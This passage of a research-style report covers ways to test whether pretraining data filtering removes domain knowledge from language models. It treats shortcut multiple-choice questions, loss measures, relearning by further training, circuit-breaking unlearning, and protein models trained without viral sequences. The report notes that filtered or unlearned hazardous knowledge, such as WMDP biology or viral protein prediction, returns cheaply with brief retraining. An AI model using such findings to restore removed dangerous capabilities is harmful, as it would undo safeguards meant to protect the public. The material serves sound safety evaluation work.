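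Such scores can shift after very little training. In a separate check, O'Brien and colleagues gave two finished models, one filtered and one not, extra training on multiple-choice questions amounting to less than 0.01% of the tokens the models had already trained on. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, rose by 7.6 points for the filtered model and 9.7 for the unfiltered one. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 2 to 3 points. Text at the end of training probably has an unusually large effect, but O'Brien and colleagues also made their replacements at that stage.

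The control can also solve this problem if unrelated text in its corpus is replaced with the same documents used for the filtered model. The replacements then can't explain a difference between the two models.

### Loss on text about the domain

The least demanding test measures how well the model predicts unseen text about the target domain. It works even for models too small to answer questions. Rathi and Radford tried exam questions on their smaller models, but those trained on unfiltered data scored too low for them to tell whether filtering had any effect. They therefore measured the loss on medical papers, and on papers from biology and other fields for comparison. Much of a medical paper is ordinary English, so they also labelled the tokens and measured the loss on only the medical ones.

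A model's loss depends on how familiar it is with a style of writing as well as on what it knows. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from a corpus of educational web pages and trained a billion-parameter model on the rest. They then trained it further on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, it predicted such papers as well as a twin whose training data had included the medical documents but which had no further training on medical papers. The filtered model could hardly have learned the missing medicine from so little text. It more likely learned how medical papers are written.

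They also measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. This is closer to a test of knowledge, and more sensitive than counting correct answers. If the probability a model assigns to the correct answer falls from 1% to 0.1%, its accuracy may stay at the level of guessing, but the loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.3.

### Questions that give away their answers

Multiple-choice tests are popular because anyone can score them automatically and the score for random guessing is known. With four options, guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions from WMDP.

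To see how much this matters, suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and gets a share $g$ of the others right by other means:

$$\text{score}=k+(1-k)\,g\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad k=\frac{\text{score}-g}{1-g}$$

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set, which means that it knew 37% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest, but only 13% if it chose the longest option on the rest. The model trained on data filtered with the word list scored 39.9%, which would mean that it knew 20% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest. But always choosing the longest option scores higher than that and requires no knowledge of biology, so the score doesn't establish that the model knew any of the answers.

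O'Brien and colleagues then gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the correct answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been correct on only about 14% of the questions, so some options must have stood out to all of them. At least one of the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before the test was published.

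O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 questions shortcut questions and scored them separately:

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Word list only | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Word list, with the classifier in the last part of training | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering with the word list lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions, but by only 8.5 on the others. The shortcut questions probably test some knowledge of biology, because removing biology from the corpus should hardly affect general tricks such as choosing the longest answer. Some of them may have only one option that is a true statement about biology, which a model that knows the subject can choose without seeing the question. The shortcut questions are therefore useful for comparing a filtered model with its twin, but a score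 of 49% on them doesn't mean the filtered model knows half the answers.

A higher test score doesn't prove that a model has learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected the models' knowledge to get worse, but scores on several tests rose. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. The rewritten papers may also have kept some true statements.

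### Two corrected tests that disagree

O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions of this test to compare their filters. The first removes the 405 shortcut questions and keeps the other 868 in multiple-choice form. The second, the completion test, hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. It leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C".

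The filtered models scored about ten points above chance on the first version and close to chance on the second. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the model filtered with the word list kept about half of the twin's advantage over chance on the first version and none on the second.

Part of the disagreement may come from shortcuts that remain in the first version. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models chose the right answer without seeing the question itself. If we subtract those 405 questions from each model's total, the three models still get between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone. If a model without the knowledge would score in that range rather than 25%, the filtered model kept between a tenth and a half of the twin's advantage. The three models are much larger than the filtered one and probably know more biology,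 so the true baseline may be near 27%.

Seeing the options also helps a model with partial knowledge. A person who knows only that a bishop moves diagonally can rule out three wrong descriptions of its move, but might not be able to give the right one without seeing the options.

The completion test can miss knowledge, because a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to its official wording. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more text, scored 65% on the first version and 46% on the completion test. Gemma 3 4B scored nine points higher than the unfiltered model on the first version, but the two were level on the completion test. A score at chance therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about the domain. The first version probably overstates the filtered models' knowledge, and the completion test probably understates it.

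Open-ended questions give the model no options to choose from, but someone then has to grade the answers. In Rathi and Radford's test with health questions, the answers after token filtering were correct less often than the twin's, and relevant or coherent only a quarter to a third as often. A garbled answer counts as wrong even if the model knows the fact. The filtered models followed everyday instructions about as well as the twin, so the garbling was at least specific to medicine.

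### Examples in the prompt

A model may fail a test on material it has learned because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer is required. GPT-2 produced French translations when its prompt included a few examples. An experimenter should therefore repeat a test with solved examples in the prompt before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

O'Brien and colleagues put 16 questions and answers in the prompt. The filtered models still did worse than their unfiltered twin, but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on target text. By this test alone, circuit breaking looks more thorough than filtering.

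The examples in the prompt can also supply the knowledge they are meant to bring out. Most of the correct Python programs that talkie wrote were slightly modified versions of programs in its prompt. To check for this, the experimenter can compare how well the model does with chess examples and with examples in the same format about another subject. If only the chess examples help, the model may have learned from them, and the experimenter should check whether the answers could be worked out from the examples.

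Filtering can also remove practice with the test format if many of the removed documents were exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this possibility by training the models further on multiple-choice questions, excluding any that their word list flagged. On the version of the test without shortcut questions, this training raised the unfiltered model's score from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

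### Catching up with the twin

The most demanding test is to train the model further on text about the target domain and measure how much training it needs to catch up with the twin. If the knowledge is suppressed but still in the weights, a little training should bring it back. A model that never had the knowledge should need more, because it has to learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models needed over ten times as much further training to regain the domain as models whose knowledge had only been suppressed. Their most informative comparison was further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which undid much of the suppression from circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the target questions unchanged. Since the filtered models didn't improve, the Wikipedia text evidently didn't teach the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge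 all along.

The difference between filtering and unlearning can be much smaller when researchers use loss to measure whether a model has caught up. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, catching up after token removal took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as after unlearning, but catching up after document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The models and filters also differed from those of O'Brien and colleagues, so the measure may not be the only reason. But if a model can lower its loss by learning the style of medical papers, a test based on loss will make missing knowledge look easy to restore.

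A model can learn a removed domain quickly even if the filter didn't leak. When Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for replies to check in chess, models that had never received it reached the required level with less than 1% of the tokens a new model needed, or up to 7.5% if the count includes the steps used to restart training. To test whether this advantage came from prior training in general, they invented a control rule that applied the same relabelling to every correct move. The rule was as regular as the real one but no longer described an escape from check. New models learned both rules at about the same speed, but the models that had never been taught to answer a check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the relabelled rule as for the real one. They had therefore already learned something specific to check from the rest of the game.

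The models also needed less training to learn the skill as they improved at everything else. Marosi and Antal found the same for skills withheld from models trained on web text. A filtered model that catches up faster than a weaker one may therefore simply be a better learner.

A similar control for a model trained without chess could be records of an invented game in which bishops and knights have swapped moves. If the model learns real chess much faster than the invented game, it already knew something about how the pieces move. The test can't show whether that knowledge came from leaked documents or from inference.

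### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtered models can still use target knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

A model with a search tool could look up what its training left out, which matters to a developer. But the ablation claim is about what the model learned in training, so looking up the missing information doesn't refute it. Someone who has never played chess can read in a rulebook that bishops move diagonally and then answer a question about bishops. Doing so requires understanding English, which a model trained without chess should still be able to do.

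A filtered model might fail a test because it has lost the words needed to understand the questions. The filtered models succeeded when the abstract was in the prompt, which makes that explanation unlikely and supports the conclusion that filtering removed the knowledge. Models treated with circuit breaking failed many of the questions even with the answer in the prompt, so their failure without it doesn't show that they lack the knowledge.

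A model may recognise text from a domain it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of their filtered models, and these could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as classifiers trained on the unfiltered twin's activity. The filtered models' classifiers were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models mainly distinguish text like their training data from text unlike it.

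The prompt is a bigger problem when the experiment tests whether a model forms a concept unaided, because a question that describes the concept gives the model part of what it was supposed to come up with. The experimenter can ask the control model the same question about an invented concept. If the model discusses the invented concept just as fluently, its answers show only that it can follow a description.

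### Protein models trained without viruses

Researchers have also tested filtering on proteins, where the boundary of the domain is easier to draw than in text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from a collection of almost 50 million sequences. The collection records which organism each sequence comes from, so they could filter by origin instead of training a classifier.

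The experiment used four filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, 0.11% of the collection. The next two covered viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus (0.26%), and then all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%. Models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the same number of tokens with and without the filters, except that only the two widest filters were used for the largest model.

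The loss here is the error in predicting hidden amino acids of viral proteins. The mutation score is the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations, averaged over 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins.

| Parameters | Rise in loss without viral proteins | Further rise without similar proteins | Change in mutation score without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
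| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

On other proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any size. On viral proteins, training without them had almost no effect in the smallest models, but the effect grew at every step up in size because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered model's viral mutation score improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered model's, compared with 99% for the score on other proteins.

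The similar proteins are a form of cross-domain leakage. The table shows that removing them made no detectable difference to the smallest models but raised the loss of the largest 1.5 times as much as removing the viral proteins had.

The effect varied widely across virus families, which the averages don't show. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the rise in loss in the largest model. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best, so their predictions had the most room to worsen. Filtering out chess could have an equally uneven effect, removing much of the model's knowledge of opening theory but hardly any of its knowledge of tournaments, so the experimenter should score the parts of a domain separately.

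When Maiwald and colleagues further trained the filtered models on the removed sequences, average performance on viral proteins rose to match that of the unfiltered models at every model size. This took less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training, and the computation cost under $80 even for the largest model.

Another of their experiments shows why the twin should get the same further training. They trained both of the largest models, the filtered one and its twin, on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Before this training, the twin's mutation score on viral proteins was about 0.116 higher than the filtered model's. The filtered model's score then rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which would have closed 63% of the gap if the twin's score had not changed. But the twin improved too and stayed 0.091 ahead, so only about a fifth of the gap closed.

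Several of these results agree with findings on text. Filtering harmed the target domain much more than the rest, and the harm grew with model size, just as the compute slowdown did in Rathi and Radford's medical models. Translation is an exception among the text results. After Briakou and colleagues removed the foreign text, their larger model kept far more of its ability to translate than their smaller one did.

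Studies conflict on whether larger models need more data to relearn a filtered domain. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens to catch up, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew, partly because they gave larger models more training text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. But Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models also needed slightly fewer tokens in total as they grew, from 130,000 at the smallest size to 100,000 at the largest, so the amount of original training doesn't fully explain the conflict. Maiwald and colleagues' larger models learned faster but had a larger gap to close. Viral proteins may also have less in common with other proteins than medical papers have with educational web pages, which would leave a filtered protein model with more to learn.

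Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also stopped training after 150,000 steps, less than a third as many as the original models of this design. At the two largest sizes, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training ended.
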